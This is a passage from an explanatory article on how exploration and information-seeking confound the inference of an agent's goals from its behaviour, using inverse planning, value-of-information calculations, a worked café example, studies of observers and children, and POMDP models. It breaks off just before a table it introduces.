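# Exploration and information-seeking as a confound in goal inference

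## What are information-seeking actions, and how are goals inferred from behaviour?

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from its observed behaviour. People do it when they watch one another, economists do it with purchases, and AI researchers do it with records of what a trained system did. Even an ordinary action can be hard to interpret, because it may be meant to achieve something or to learn something. Someone who presses on a door may want to open it or to find out whether it is locked. *Learning or doing?* (Croom, Zhou and Firestone, 2024) uses this example, along with a toe dipped in a pool, which may be the start of a swim or a test of the temperature. The push on the door looks much the same either way, but the two interpretations lead to different predictions. If the door opens, someone who wanted to go in will walk through, while someone checking that the building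 was secure will look for the key to lock it.

An agent takes a pragmatic action to bring about a state of the world it wants, as when it presses a door to get inside. An information-seeking action, or epistemic action, is one it takes at least partly to reduce its own uncertainty, as when it presses the door to find out about the lock.

### Reading goals from choices

The simplest formal version of goal inference is the economists' idea of revealed preference. If a shopper takes an apple when a pear cost the same, we infer that the shopper wanted the apple at least as much as the pear. The estimate is more precise when we also know what the person gave up. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) point out in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions* that observers tend to infer that someone who gives up a lot to reach a goal values it highly.

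Inverse planning extends this from single purchases to whole courses of action. The observer starts with a model of how an agent plans, runs it for each goal the agent might have, and asks which goal would have made the planner act as observed. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, built a well-known version for agents moving through mazes. Real agents don't always take the best step, so the model needs some room for error, and the usual device is the softmax choice rule:

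$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta V_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V_g(a')}}$$

Here $P(a \mid g)$ is the probability that an agent with goal $g$ takes action $a$. The term $V_g(a)$ is how well the agent can expect to do after that action (in the mazes, the negative of the cost of the remaining path), and the sum in the denominator runs over every available action. The parameter $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses uniformly at random, and at very high $\beta$ it almost always takes the best action.

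Suppose an agent at a fork wants something that is 3 steps away by the left path and 5 by the right. It goes left about 88% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but only about 60% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$.

Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

$$P(g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid g)\,P(g)$$

The probability of a goal given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given that goal, times the goal's prior probability. If the agent at the fork was equally likely to want a second thing, 3 steps away by the right path and 5 by the left, an observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ and sees it take one step left raises the probability of the first goal from 50% to 88%.

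People seem to reason in roughly this way. Baker and colleagues showed sixteen participants short animations of a dot crossing a simple maze, and asked at various points which of three marked goals it was heading for. In two of the conditions the dot took the same detour round a wall, and the only difference was that the wall had a gap in one of them. When there was a gap, viewers thought the dot was less likely to be heading for the goal the gap led to, since a dot with that goal would have gone straight through.

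That inference is sound only if the dot knew about the gap. Baker and colleagues assumed that it did. The agent in their models has complete perceptual access to its surroundings, so its beliefs match the world. They acknowledged this and sketched a more general scheme with separate beliefs, but in the models they tested, the agent had nothing to find out.

### Moves that looked wasted

Theories of planning in the early 1990s had much the same gap, because they took the point of an action to be physical progress towards a goal and counted any action that made no progress as a mistake. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, tested this view on Tetris, the video game in which shapes fall one at a time and the player turns and shifts them to fill complete rows. Tetris is a hard test for the idea that people act to gain information. Players have little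 time, and every keystroke moves the piece nearer to its final position or further from it, so good players should make no unnecessary keystrokes.

Tetris players appeared to waste many rotations. A piece with four distinct orientations should need 1.5 rotations on average if the player first decides where it goes and then turns it, but players rotated every type of piece more than expected. Some rotations came within a tenth of a second, before the piece had fully entered the screen and well before anyone could have chosen a place for it. Kirsh and Maglio considered whether these were false starts by players acting on an early guess, but undoing a false start can take up to three further rotations, and experts kept making the extra turns.

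Kirsh and Maglio proposed that the rotations helped players think. Rotating a piece that is still coming into view exposes its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting does. Players did this most when neither the shape of the visible part nor its column identified the piece. When the column did identify it, they rotated no more than they did for unambiguous pieces, although no player reported noticing that pieces start in different columns. Players can also rotate a piece on the screen instead of in their heads. Rotating it on the screen can take as little as a tenth of a second, while mental rotation takes around a second by Kirsh and Maglio's estimate, which came from a pilot test with only three players.

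In the clearest and rarest case, about 1% of drops, the player first moved the piece to the wall and back, apparently to count the columns. Intermediate players ordinarily dropped a piece from an average of about 13 squares up, and experts from nearly 16, but after a trip to the wall the averages were 19 and 20. Columns are harder to judge from a greater height, so players checked when an error was most likely. A high drop also leaves more time for fidgeting, so the height alone doesn't show that players were checking, but fidgeting doesn't explain why the piece would go to the wall and return to its column.

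### Can one action be both?

Kirsh and Maglio defined an epistemic action as one whose primary function is to make thinking quicker, more reliable or less demanding of memory. The definition covers both scouting for a campsite and tying a string round a finger as a reminder. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, objected that epistemic and pragmatic actions overlap so much that something must be wrong with the distinction. On this view, the two may not be types of action in the same sense, and the term "epistemic action" stops being useful if it covers too much.

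The same action can both advance a goal and gather information. Kirsh and Maglio conceded that a Tetris player who turns a piece towards its final orientation may identify it by the same keystroke, which often makes the relative weight of the two functions hard to measure. *Transposing human action research to design*, a 2025 study, found the same overlap in design work. Six designers working on a shelving system for a shop often learned something from steps meant to settle part of the design, and the steps they took to learn something often ended up in the design.

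Neth and Müller (2008) had already given a good reply to Loader's objection in *Thinking by Doing and Doing by Thinking*. They argue that an action is epistemic or pragmatic only relative to a goal. Turning a Tetris piece has a practical result, since it changes the screen. The player makes that change to identify the shape, which is a mental result, and identifies the shape in order to place the piece. The puzzle comes from switching between these levels. If "epistemic" and "pragmatic" name functions of an action, one action can have both to different degrees.

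Active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which agents act so as to bring their observations into line with what they expect and prefer, has a formula for the degrees. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (2016) splits the value of a course of action into two parts, which in simplified notation are:

$$\text{value} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(o)\big]}_{\text{extrinsic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(q(s \mid o)\,\|\,q(s)\big)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

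The first term is high when the agent expects outcomes $o$ that it prefers, since preferences are expressed as probabilities in the theory. The second is the distance $D$ that the agent expects its beliefs $q$ about the hidden state $s$ to move once it sees the outcome. Most actions will score something on both terms. An agent that is unsure of its surroundings will usually favour actions with high epistemic value, according to *Resilience and active inference* (2022), while one that knows them well will lean towards the outcomes it prefers. Loader's worry about definitions still partly applies, because nearly all actions are information-seeking if any action that teaches the agent something counts. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of an action's appeal came from what the agent expected to learn.

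Observers can often tell whether someone is acting to gain information or for another purpose. In 2024, Croom and colleagues filmed people shaking a closed box, either to learn what was inside or to do something to the contents, such as shuffle them. A hundred observers sorted the 216 videos successfully, even when told only that some showed "learning" and others "doing". Observers often erred in the 2023 study, where every player was trying to learn something and they had to say what. They chose correctly 76% of the time in the first experiment and about 64% when the boxes held identical contents, against 50% for guessing. These observers relied on seeing the whole movement, which is missing from a list of choices (which door, which path, which file).

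### What information is worth

An agent that gives up time or money to learn something can be entirely rational. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it can learn something before it chooses. It is the expected value of the best choice after learning, minus the value of the best choice now:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(a) \mid o\big]\Big] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\big]$$

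$U(a)$ is the reward from action $a$, the number the model uses to represent how much the agent wants the action's outcome, and $o$ is whatever the agent might observe before taking that action.

Suppose a visitor wants to get into a building. The side door is close by and is worth 10 if it is open and 0 if it is locked, which the visitor thinks are equally likely. The main entrance is always open but a long walk away, so it is worth 6. Without more information, the main entrance is the better choice, because the side door is worth only 5 on average. If a porter could first tell the visitor whether the side door is open, the visitor would get 10 half the time and 6 the other half, which averages 8. The information is therefore worth 2, and calling the porter makes sense if the effort of calling lowers the payoff by less than that. A visitor who was 90% sure that the side door was open would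 gain only 0.6 from the information, and one who was certain would gain nothing. Information is also worth nothing if no answer would change the choice.

Information is more valuable to an agent that can use it repeatedly. Such an agent faces a trade-off between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (choosing the option it currently believes is best). A visitor who will come every day for a year has far more reason to try the side door once than a visitor who will never return.

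Kirsh and Maglio drew on the same cost-benefit reasoning, but they saw that the standard calculation falls short because it assumes an agent that thinks instantly and without error. For such an agent, turning a fully visible Tetris piece has no value, because everything it needs is already on the screen. Human players gain from the turn because rotating a shape mentally is slow. So the value of an epistemic action can depend on how the agent thinks, and an agent that can see everything relevant may still have something to work out.

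### Four sources of exploratory behaviour

When an agent interacts with something for no obvious gain, its behaviour has at least four possible explanations, and an observer would draw a different conclusion about what the agent wants from each.

The first possibility is that the information serves another goal, as it does for the visitor with two doors, and the act itself may look unrelated to that goal. Wilutzky (2015), in *Emotions as pragmatic and epistemic actions*, describes a case from the ethologist Hinde, who watched birds make threat displays at approaching rivals. The display looks like anger, yet in most cases the bird then fled. Hinde proposed that the bird was testing whether the rival meant to attack or would back off. An observer who took the display for a wish to fight would usually be wrong about what the bird did next.

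Curiosity, by contrast, is seeking information for its own sake, as when a child tries the door of a house they will never enter. This act has zero value under the value-of-information formula because no later choice depends on the answer, but it still has epistemic value in the active-inference sum. Whether curiosity is a goal in its own right is an empirical question.

Another information-seeking action is checking, where the agent already has a belief and acts to make sure of it. The trip to the wall in Tetris is a check, and so is Wilutzky's example of repeatedly touching something that is being heated. A check can be worthwhile even when the agent is nearly certain. If there is a 1% chance that the front door is unlocked, and a burglary would cost 1,000, then going back to look is worth up to 10. Checking that continues after the doubt is gone needs another explanation.

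Finally, the behaviour may be random variation, as when someone leans on a door while talking on the phone. In the softmax rule, a low $\beta$ produces purposeless detours and reversals, and an observer whose model leaves out uncertainty may have to attribute a purposeful search to such noise. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) distinguishes exploration from random behaviour by its dependence on what the agent does not know. The Tetris players' behaviour met this test, since they were more likely to rotate a half-hidden piece early when doing so would reveal which piece it was. The test is imperfect because variability can itself be a way of exploring. Researchers therefore separate directed exploration, in which an agent chooses an option because it is informative, from random exploration, in which it learns by varying its choices.

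### What "confound" means here

A confound is a second cause that would produce the same result as the cause under study. In goal inference, the result is an action and the suspected cause is a preference, but the agent may instead have acted to learn something it didn't know.

An agent's ignorance alone is enough to confound inferences about its goals. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained an agent's route past several places to eat, without knowing how much the agent knew. The properties used to model their explanations included that the agent preferred one doughnut shop to another and that it didn't know the other shop was open.

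Information-seeking goes a step further, because the agent's uncertainty actively draws it towards something. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) describes a maze in which one arm holds a reward and another a punishment, and the agent does not know which is which. A bottom arm holds only a cue that tells them apart. People most often visit the bottom arm first and then collect the reward. That first move could mean that the agent likes something in the bottom arm, or that it wants the reward and doesn't know where it is. Both accounts predict the move about equally well, so by Bayes' rule seeing it barely changes their relative odds. An observer who never considered the second account will still become fairly confident of the first. The next move need not correct this observer, who can decide that the agent had two goals, to visit the bottom arm and then to get the reward.

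## How is information-seeking mistaken for a preference?

The mistake can arise in a choice as simple as where to eat lunch. A newcomer starts a job near two cafés and will eat lunch at one of them every working day until the job ends. Café A belongs to a chain the newcomer knows well, and a lunch there is worth 5. Café B is unfamiliar, and every lunch there will be worth 10 if it suits the newcomer and 0 if it doesn't. The newcomer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it suits them, so a lunch at B is worth 3 on average. One lunch there is enough to find out whether it does.

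On the last day of the job the newcomer should go to A, since 5 beats 3. With ten lunches left they should start with B, even though they still expect to enjoy it less. If B suits them, they can eat there all ten days and collect 100. If it doesn't, they have wasted one lunch and can spend the other nine at A, which comes to 45. On average that gives

$$0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 45 = 61.5$$

while ten lunches at A are worth only 50.

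The advantage of trying B comes entirely from the later days. Going to B today loses 2 on average, the difference between 5 and 3, but it gives the newcomer a 0.3 chance of gaining an extra 5 on every remaining day, an average gain of 1.5 a day. One later lunch can't make up for the loss, but two can. Trying B first therefore becomes the better choice at three lunches, where it is worth 16 against 15. With two lunches left, it is worth 9.5 against 10. A newcomer who means to try B should do it straight away, because with plenty of lunches left each day of delay loses another 1.5 on average. So the exploratory visit tends to come at the very start, when an observer has seen nothing else.

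The same sum shows how hopeful the newcomer has to be. Write $p$ for the chance that B suits them and $n$ for their horizon, the number of lunches left. Trying B first is better when

$$10pn + (1-p)\,5(n-1) > 5n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{1}{n+1}$$

On the last day, café B is worth trying only if it has more than a 1 in 2 chance of being better. With ten lunches left, a little over 1 in 11 is enough, and with 99 left, a little over 1 in 100. Someone who has just taken a permanent job has many lunches left, so they should try almost any café that might be better.

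### What one visit tells two observers

Two colleagues, Nora and Omar, see the newcomer walk into B on the first day and wonder whether the newcomer prefers it. Each starts with even odds on two hypotheses. The newcomer gives B either a 0.7 chance of being worth 10, which makes it 2 better than A on average, or a 0.3 chance, which makes it 2 worse.

Nora treats the lunch as a one-off choice by someone who knows what they like. She uses the softmax choice rule with a sensitivity of $\beta = 1$. The gap is 2, as it was for the agent at the fork, so a single choice again moves her from even odds to 88% sure, this time that the newcomer prefers B.

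Omar knows that the newcomer has ten lunches left and has never been inside B. If the newcomer gives B a 0.7 chance, trying it first is worth 83.5. If they give it a 0.3 chance, trying it first is worth 61.5. Both exceed the 50 they would get by going to A every day, so Omar expected the visit under both hypotheses, and his probability for each stays at 50%.

Omar does learn a little, because the newcomer could also have gone to A today and tried B tomorrow. Waiting a day to try B lowers the newcomer's expected reward by 3.5 if B has a 0.7 chance and by 1.5 if it has a 0.3 chance. A softmax agent would therefore go to B on the first day about 97% of the time in the hopeful case and 82% in the doubtful one, which raises Omar's probability for the hopeful case to 54%. The table repeats this calculation for shorter horizons, using $\beta = 1$ for the day's choice and assuming that the newcomer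 follows the best plan afterwards.

| Lunches left | Lead of B over A if B has a 0.7 chance | Lead of B over A if B has a 0.3 chance | Probability that the newcomer expected B to be better, after one visit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 88% |
| 2 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 72% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 57% |
| 4 or more | 3.5 | 1.5 | 54% |

Nora's figure is correct for the last day of the job. She applied Bayes' rule properly but wrongly assumed a horizon of one. With even one more lunch to come, she should have been noticeably less sure, and with four or more, the visit gives almost no evidence of what the newcomer expected.

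Assuming that the newcomer is more rational doesn't correct her mistake. At $\beta = 2$ she becomes 98% sure that the newcomer prefers B, while Omar drops to 51%. When an agent pursues its best option more consistently, an observer who assumes the wrong horizon misreads it with more confidence.

The softmax rule isn't responsible for the gap either, since the gap remains when the newcomer never errs. If the observer starts out thinking that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a visit to B on the last day shows that $p$ is above 1/2, and the observer's average estimate of it rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With ten lunches left, the visit shows only that $p$ is above 1/11, and the estimate rises only to about 0.55.

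Omar knows two facts about the newcomer's situation that Nora doesn't. He couldn't have learned either from the visit itself, because a contractor on their last day and a permanent employee on their first day look the same going through the door.

### Which later choices settle it

By the second day the newcomer knows what B is like. If B is worth 10, it beats A by 5, and a softmax agent with $\beta = 1$ goes back more than 99% of the time. If B is worth 0, the agent goes back less than 1% of the time. The second lunch is therefore strong evidence of whether the newcomer likes B, unlike the first, which was almost no evidence.

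A return to B is weaker evidence about what the newcomer expected on the first day, which is the question the colleagues began with. It raises an observer's confidence in the hopeful hypothesis from 50% to only 70%, because a doubtful newcomer also has a 30% chance of finding that B is good. "Does the newcomer prefer B?" could therefore be asking what the newcomer hoped for or what they found. Only what they found matters for predicting the remaining lunches.

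Now suppose the newcomer is disappointed by B and spends the other nine days at A. Nora will eventually infer that the newcomer prefers A, but she will underestimate how strongly. The softmax rule with $\beta = 1$ best fits one lunch at B and nine at A if A is ahead by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. The newcomer, who has now tried both, puts A ahead by 5. Nora's estimate is too low because she treats the newcomer's deliberate trial of B as a mistake.

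Omar can read the same sequence as a sign that the newcomer didn't know B beforehand, since someone who tried B and didn't like it would visit once and then switch permanently. An agent that already knew both cafés, and found one 5 better than the other, would go to B and then to A less than 1% of the time. A newcomer with ten lunches left and a 0.3 chance of liking B would do so about 57% of the time.

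This example is simpler than real cafés because one lunch was enough for the agent to judge B. If the quality of B's food varies from day to day, an agent with enough lunches left may return after a poor meal to check whether it was bad luck. The second visit is then no better evidence that the agent likes B than the first was. The observer's best evidence is choices made late, when the agent can no longer use anything it learns. Some experiments create such choices by varying the horizon, the number of choices the agent has left.

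### Ignorance that looks like dislike

The opposite mistake happens when an agent doesn't explore. If the newcomer has two lunches instead of ten, and the same 0.3 chance of liking B, trying B has an expected value of 9.5, compared with 10 for going to A on both days. They therefore go to A both times and never find out whether they like B.

Suppose Nora knows that three in ten newcomers would like B. She watches this one go to A twice and again assumes the choices were informed. If they were, someone who liked B would have passed up an extra 5 two days in a row, so her estimate of the chance that this newcomer would like B falls from 30% to about 1 in 50,000. It should stay at 30%, because the newcomer didn't know what B was really like and so their choices couldn't depend on it.

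Observers can learn an agent's preferences from its choices only if the agent already knows what it likes. *Beliefs about desires* (Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a friend shopping for food. At her local market, her purchases show what she likes. In a foreign country, where she has never tasted the foods, they show only her best guess, which may reveal little about her lasting preferences.

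An observer who mistakes a trial for a preference can usually correct the error by watching longer, because a disappointed agent stops going back. The opposite error, mistaking a decision not to try something for dislike, can last indefinitely. A newcomer who thinks B has only a 1 in 20 chance of being better than A shouldn't try it even with ten lunches left, since trying it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 11. They will eat at A ten times in a row, and if their estimate is accurate, one in twenty such newcomers would have been better off at B every day. Each lunch at A makes Nora surer that they dislike B, but gives her no further evidence of it, because neither she nor the newcomer learns anything about B from those visits.

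An observer could test whether the newcomer prefers B or is only curious about it by giving them a free taste of B's food and seeing where they go next. An observer who can't intervene has to infer the agent's beliefs and desires together.

### How well do people tell the two apart by watching?

Nora and Omar saw only which door the newcomer went through. People who watch one another usually see much more, and in the box-shaking experiments by Croom and colleagues, observers could often use that extra detail to tell what a player was trying to learn. Each of 16 players shook a closed box in two rounds, once to tell whether it held 5 coins or 15, and once to tell whether it held a ball or a cube. A hundred observers then watched silent pairs of videos, each pair showing one player in both rounds, and had to say which round was for counting and which was for judging shape. They were right 76%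 of the time on average, and only four of the hundred scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Players tended to shake the box up and down when counting and to tilt it from side to side when judging shape.

The researchers made the game harder to test whether observers recognised what the player was trying to find out or only how well the player was doing it. Only 4 of 18 players guessed correctly in both rounds. Observers' accuracy fell to 66% but stayed above chance even for players who were wrong both times. So an attempt to learn can be recognisable even when the agent learns nothing.

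A more serious worry was that coins and a single large object move differently in a box, so observers might have been reacting to the contents. Croom and colleagues therefore put the same 20 small cubes in the box for both rounds and let the players believe the contents differed. Observers were 64% accurate in this version. Nearly half of the original advantage over guessing had disappeared, which suggests that the contents, or the ease of the first game, had helped observers. Accuracy was no lower when new observers got two sentences of explanation instead of a full description of the game.

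These observers had to choose between two things a player might want to know. In the café case, the question is whether the agent wants to know something or wants the thing itself. Croom and colleagues left that question to future work, giving the example of someone who crosses a piece of ground either to reach a destination or to scout the terrain. Observers could tell learning from doing in the box-shaking videos that Croom and colleagues presented in 2024.

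In *Learning looks different from doing*, a fuller account with four experiments, observers also had to name the exact aim of the action in each video. They confused one way of doing something with another, or one kind of learning with another, more often than they confused learning with doing. People seem to sort an action into learning or doing as well as into its particular aim. Observers also drew this distinction when they described the videos in their own words.

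Box-shaking is a favourable case, though, because the two purposes call for different movements. Someone shuffling the contents has no reason to pause and feel how they settle. But a person walking to a café to try it out walks much like one who loves the place. Picking up a bottle is similarly ambiguous. Varga (2024), in *Intuiting Informavores*, a dissertation on how infants understand information-seeking, gives the example of a person who may grasp a bottle to drink or to feel whether it is cold. Varga points out that almost any action can serve to gather information. Varga also notes that the 2023 box experiments gave observers a short list of things the player might want to know, which leaves open how people recognise an action as information-gathering in the first place.

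Croom and colleagues partly answered this in their fifth experiment, where they showed people the videos and asked why the players were shaking the boxes. 75% gave an answer about finding something out, which is high for an open question. But shaking a closed box is a much more obvious attempt to find something out than getting lunch is.

Varga proposes that observers get around the problem by expecting people who seek information to look for what bears on their goals, to be drawn to what is new to them, and to search efficiently. The newcomer's first lunch at B fits the first two expectations, since they have nine more lunches to plan and have never been to B. An observer could learn more from the third. If a menu in B's window would settle the question in a minute, a newcomer who ignores it and buys a whole lunch looks more like someone who already wants to eat at B. An observer can use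 this test if they know what quicker ways of finding out were available, but a record of choices alone rarely includes that.

### When watchers judge by results

Learning by acting can produce evidence the learner wasn't seeking, which may mislead observers. Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, tested this with recordings of people who could grab and throw four balls bouncing around a touchscreen. Some players wanted to know which of two labelled balls was heavier, and others whether the two attracted or repelled each other. Then 110 adults each watched sixteen 45-second clips and decided whether the player was testing mass or force.

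They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 67% for players testing force and 53% for players testing mass. It was clearly above chance in five of the eight combinations of conditions, and the three exceptions were all tests of mass.

Some of the difference between force and mass comes from a bias towards answering "force". Observers gave that answer in 1,001 of 1,760 judgements, although exactly half the clips showed tests of force. They said "force" for 67% of the players who were testing force and for 47% of those who weren't. The gap of 20 percentage points is the better measure of what they could see, and it is modest.

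People identified a player's aim more accurately when the player's actions had produced good evidence. Droop and Bramley calculated how much an ideal observer could have learned from each clip about the property the player was testing. People identified the aim 66% of the time when that observer would have ended up well informed, and 54% of the time when it would have stayed uncertain. They were also more likely to answer "mass" when the clip had left the force unclear. They seem to have inferred what the player wanted to know partly from what the play revealed.

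Inferring what people want to know from the evidence they produce is often sensible, since people who want to know something tend to produce evidence about it. The inference fails when the evidence arises on its own. In clips where the balls attracted each other and ball A was heavier, observers correctly identified players testing mass only 33% of the time, well below chance. Droop and Bramley rule out the explanation that players revealed less when the balls attracted. A likelier reason, though they didn't test it, is that two balls drawing together look like a test of attraction whatever the player intended. The newcomer's colleagues could make a similar mistake if they see a cheerful lunch at B and conclude that the newcomer went there for the food.

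When observers explained their answers, many described what the player did. They took moving one ball gently towards the other without touching it, or leaving the balls alone to see what happened, as a test of force, and crashing the balls together as a test of mass. Observers who mentioned such a strategy were more accurate. Some reasoned by elimination, and one wrote that the player hadn't done the force test, so it had to be mass. This reasoning works only because there were two possible answers and the observer knew both. Droop and Bramley call a choice between two answers the most lenient way to collect such judgements.

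These experiments with adults asked observers what a person was trying to learn, or whether the person was learning or doing, but never what the person preferred. Observers usually knew that learning was a possible goal, and no experiment varied how long the agent would be able to use what it learned. An adult who is 76% accurate at judging why someone shakes a box might still make Nora's mistake at the café, where the movements don't reveal the goal and the question is about what someone likes.

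### What children expect of someone who doesn't know

Varga, Csibra and Kovács looked for the beginnings of this understanding in infants in *Infants' interpretation of information-seeking actions* (2021). They showed 24 infants, aged 14 months, an animated ball that always went after a toy duck. Later the duck and another object each jumped into a box, and the ball climbed a ladder to a platform from which it could see into both boxes. In one version the ball had already seen which object was which, so the climb was pointless. In the other it had seen only the parts that the two objects had in common, so climbing let it find out which box held the duck.

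Infants looked longer at the pointless climb, an average of 18.2 seconds, compared with 13.1 for the useful one. Researchers usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so infants may have understood the useful climb as a way of finding out where the duck was. Varga and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, that infants might expect a ball that knows where the duck is to go straight there, without expecting anything in particular of an uncertain ball. The researchers also measured infants' pupils and found no reliable difference.

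The dissertation adds evidence for the other two expectations. Infants expected an agent to explore new objects over familiar ones, and they looked longer when an agent chose the less informative of two actions that took equal effort. Varga reports an inconclusive result on whether infants think of an uncertain agent as weighing several possibilities.

A much larger study gives reason for caution about the youngest children. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, 703 adults anticipated different actions from an agent that knew something than from one that didn't, but 521 toddlers did not distinguish between the two. Toddlers had anticipated simple goal-directed actions in pilot studies, so they could follow an agent's goal. They may have failed because they didn't understand ignorance or because the task was too hard for them.

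By four or five, children can solve a problem much like the café problem. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues introduced 16 children to two puppets, one that knew what rambutans and African cucumbers taste like and one that had never seen either. Both puppets picked the same fruit. One then said "Yum!" and the other said "Yuck!", and the children had to say which puppet had said which. Because the choices were identical, children who believed that a choice always shows a preference would have had to guess. All 16 said that the knowledgeable puppet liked its fruit. In a second experiment, one of the puppets changed its mind after a bite, and 15 of 16 children said it was the one that hadn't known the fruit.

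Children found it harder to infer which puppet was ignorant. They were told that one puppet had never tasted the chosen fruit before that day, but not which one, and had to identify it from a clue. When the clue was "Yuck!", 12 of 16 chose correctly, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result. When the clue was a change of mind, 13 of 16 chose correctly. Overall, children who had to infer this were correct 77% of the time, compared with 97% for those who already knew which puppet was ignorant, and guessing would give 50%. The groups are small, and the lower end of the margin of error for the "Yuck!" result is barely above chance.

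An observer at the café has a harder task than the children did, and less information. The children knew that exactly one puppet was ignorant, while Nora never considered that the newcomer might be. Still, Omar used the children's rule, that a change of mind suggests ignorance, when the newcomer went once to B and then back to A. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note that the children may have had a different reason for the rule, which is that someone new to a food might enjoy exploring.

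Preschoolers also consider how much effort it takes to get information. *In Pursuit of Knowledge* (Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger, 2021) tested 144 four- and five-year-olds. The children judged that an agent who turned down information it could easily get must already have known it, and that an agent who put more effort into getting information must have wanted it more. Two control studies suggest that the children weren't just associating knowledge with competence.

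Inferring that someone who turns down information already has it works as long as they would give up little to get it compared with what they could gain by using it. The inference would fail for the newcomer who has two lunches left. They turn down the chance to find out about B, and an observer following the children's rule would conclude that they already know about it. But they decline because trying B would lose them 2 on average, and what they learned could gain them at most 1.5 at the one remaining lunch.

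## How can a model of the agent include the value of information?

Omar could work out on paper what trying an unfamiliar café was worth to the newcomer because there were only two cafés and one thing to find out. His calculation can be generalized using a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP models an agent that can't see the full state of the world and plans from its belief state, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states. Inverse planning still works with this model, but the observer now has to consider what the agent might believe as well as what it might want.

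### How an ignorant agent plans

The best-known test of this approach is in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). The agent is a hungry student on a campus visited by a Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck. There are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. When the student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot, which may hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

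A POMDP of the student needs a list of the possible states $s$ (where he is and what stands in the far spot) and of his actions $a$. It also needs the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that an action turns one state into another, the probability $O(o \mid s', a)$ that he then observes $o$, and the reward $R(s,a)$. His belief state $b$ gives each state a probability. After he acts and observes something, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

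$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)$$

The sum adjusts the old belief for the effects of the action. The factor in front of it then raises the probability of the states in which the observation was likely.

Suppose the student gives the far spot a 0.7 chance of holding the Mexican truck, 0.2 of holding the Lebanese truck and 0.1 of being empty. Walking doesn't move the trucks, so only what he observes can change these probabilities. Say he would smell chillies 80% of the time if the Mexican truck were there and 10% of the time otherwise. If he smells them, his 0.7 rises to about 0.95, and if he doesn't, it falls to about 0.34. Once he can see the spot, one of the three probabilities becomes 1.

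Next, the agent scores each action from its current belief:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\,\max_{a'} Q(b_{a,o}, a')$$

The first term is the immediate reward, averaged over the states the agent thinks possible. The second is the value of the best the agent could do from its new belief $b_{a,o}$, averaged over what it might observe after the action. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The equation has no term for information. Learning something is valuable to this agent only because the maximum is inside the average over observations, so the agent picks its next action after seeing the result of the last one. The formula for the value of information also has the maximum inside the average.

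Some made-up numbers show the effect. Each step costs the student 1, and he does not discount. The Korean truck is 2 steps away and a meal there is worth 10 to him. A Mexican meal is worth 20 and a Lebanese one 0. The corner from which he can see the far spot is 5 steps away, and from that corner either truck is 3 steps further. Going straight to the Korean truck is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Walking to the corner is worth

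$$-5 + 0.7 \times (20 - 3) + 0.3 \times (10 - 3) = 9$$

because he can go on if he sees the Mexican truck and turn back if he doesn't. If he had to decide in advance to eat at the far spot, whatever was there, the plan would be worth only 0.7 × 20 − 8 = 6. So he should go and look, though he shouldn't commit to eating there.

Finally, the agent chooses by the softmax rule, now applied to its belief: $\pi(a \mid b) \propto e^{\beta Q(b,a)}$. With $\beta = 1$, the student walks to the corner 73% of the time. The randomness needs justification, since an agent that plans perfectly usually has a single best action. Economists assume that the agent sees some things the observer doesn't, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences. On this account, the agent responds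 to those things deterministically, and its choices look random only to the observer.

### Running the model backwards

The observer watches a series of actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and wants the agent's reward function $R$ and its initial belief $b_0$. Bayes' rule gives both at once:

$$P(R, b_0 \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(R, b_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid b_t; R)$$

The observer assigns a prior probability to each combination of reward and initial belief $b_0$, then multiplies it by the probability of each action the agent took, given that combination. The agent's belief $b_t$ when it takes each action comes from updating $b_0$ with what it had seen by then. So the observer has to know what the agent could see, but doesn't need direct access to its beliefs.

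Now the student walks past the Korean truck to the corner, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Suppose the observer thinks any of the three trucks could be his favourite, worth 20. If the favourite is the Mexican or the Lebanese truck, the Korean one is worth 10 and the remaining truck 0. If it is the Korean truck, the other two are worth 10 each. The observer also thinks the student expected either the Mexican truck in the far spot (with probability 0.7, against 0.2 for the Lebanese) or the Lebanese truck (0.7, against 0.2 for the Mexican). The six combinations of favourite and expectation start out equally likely. The table gives the observer's probability that each truck is the favourite, with $\beta = 1$. The last column gives the probabilities for a different observer, who assumes the student already knew what was in the far spot.

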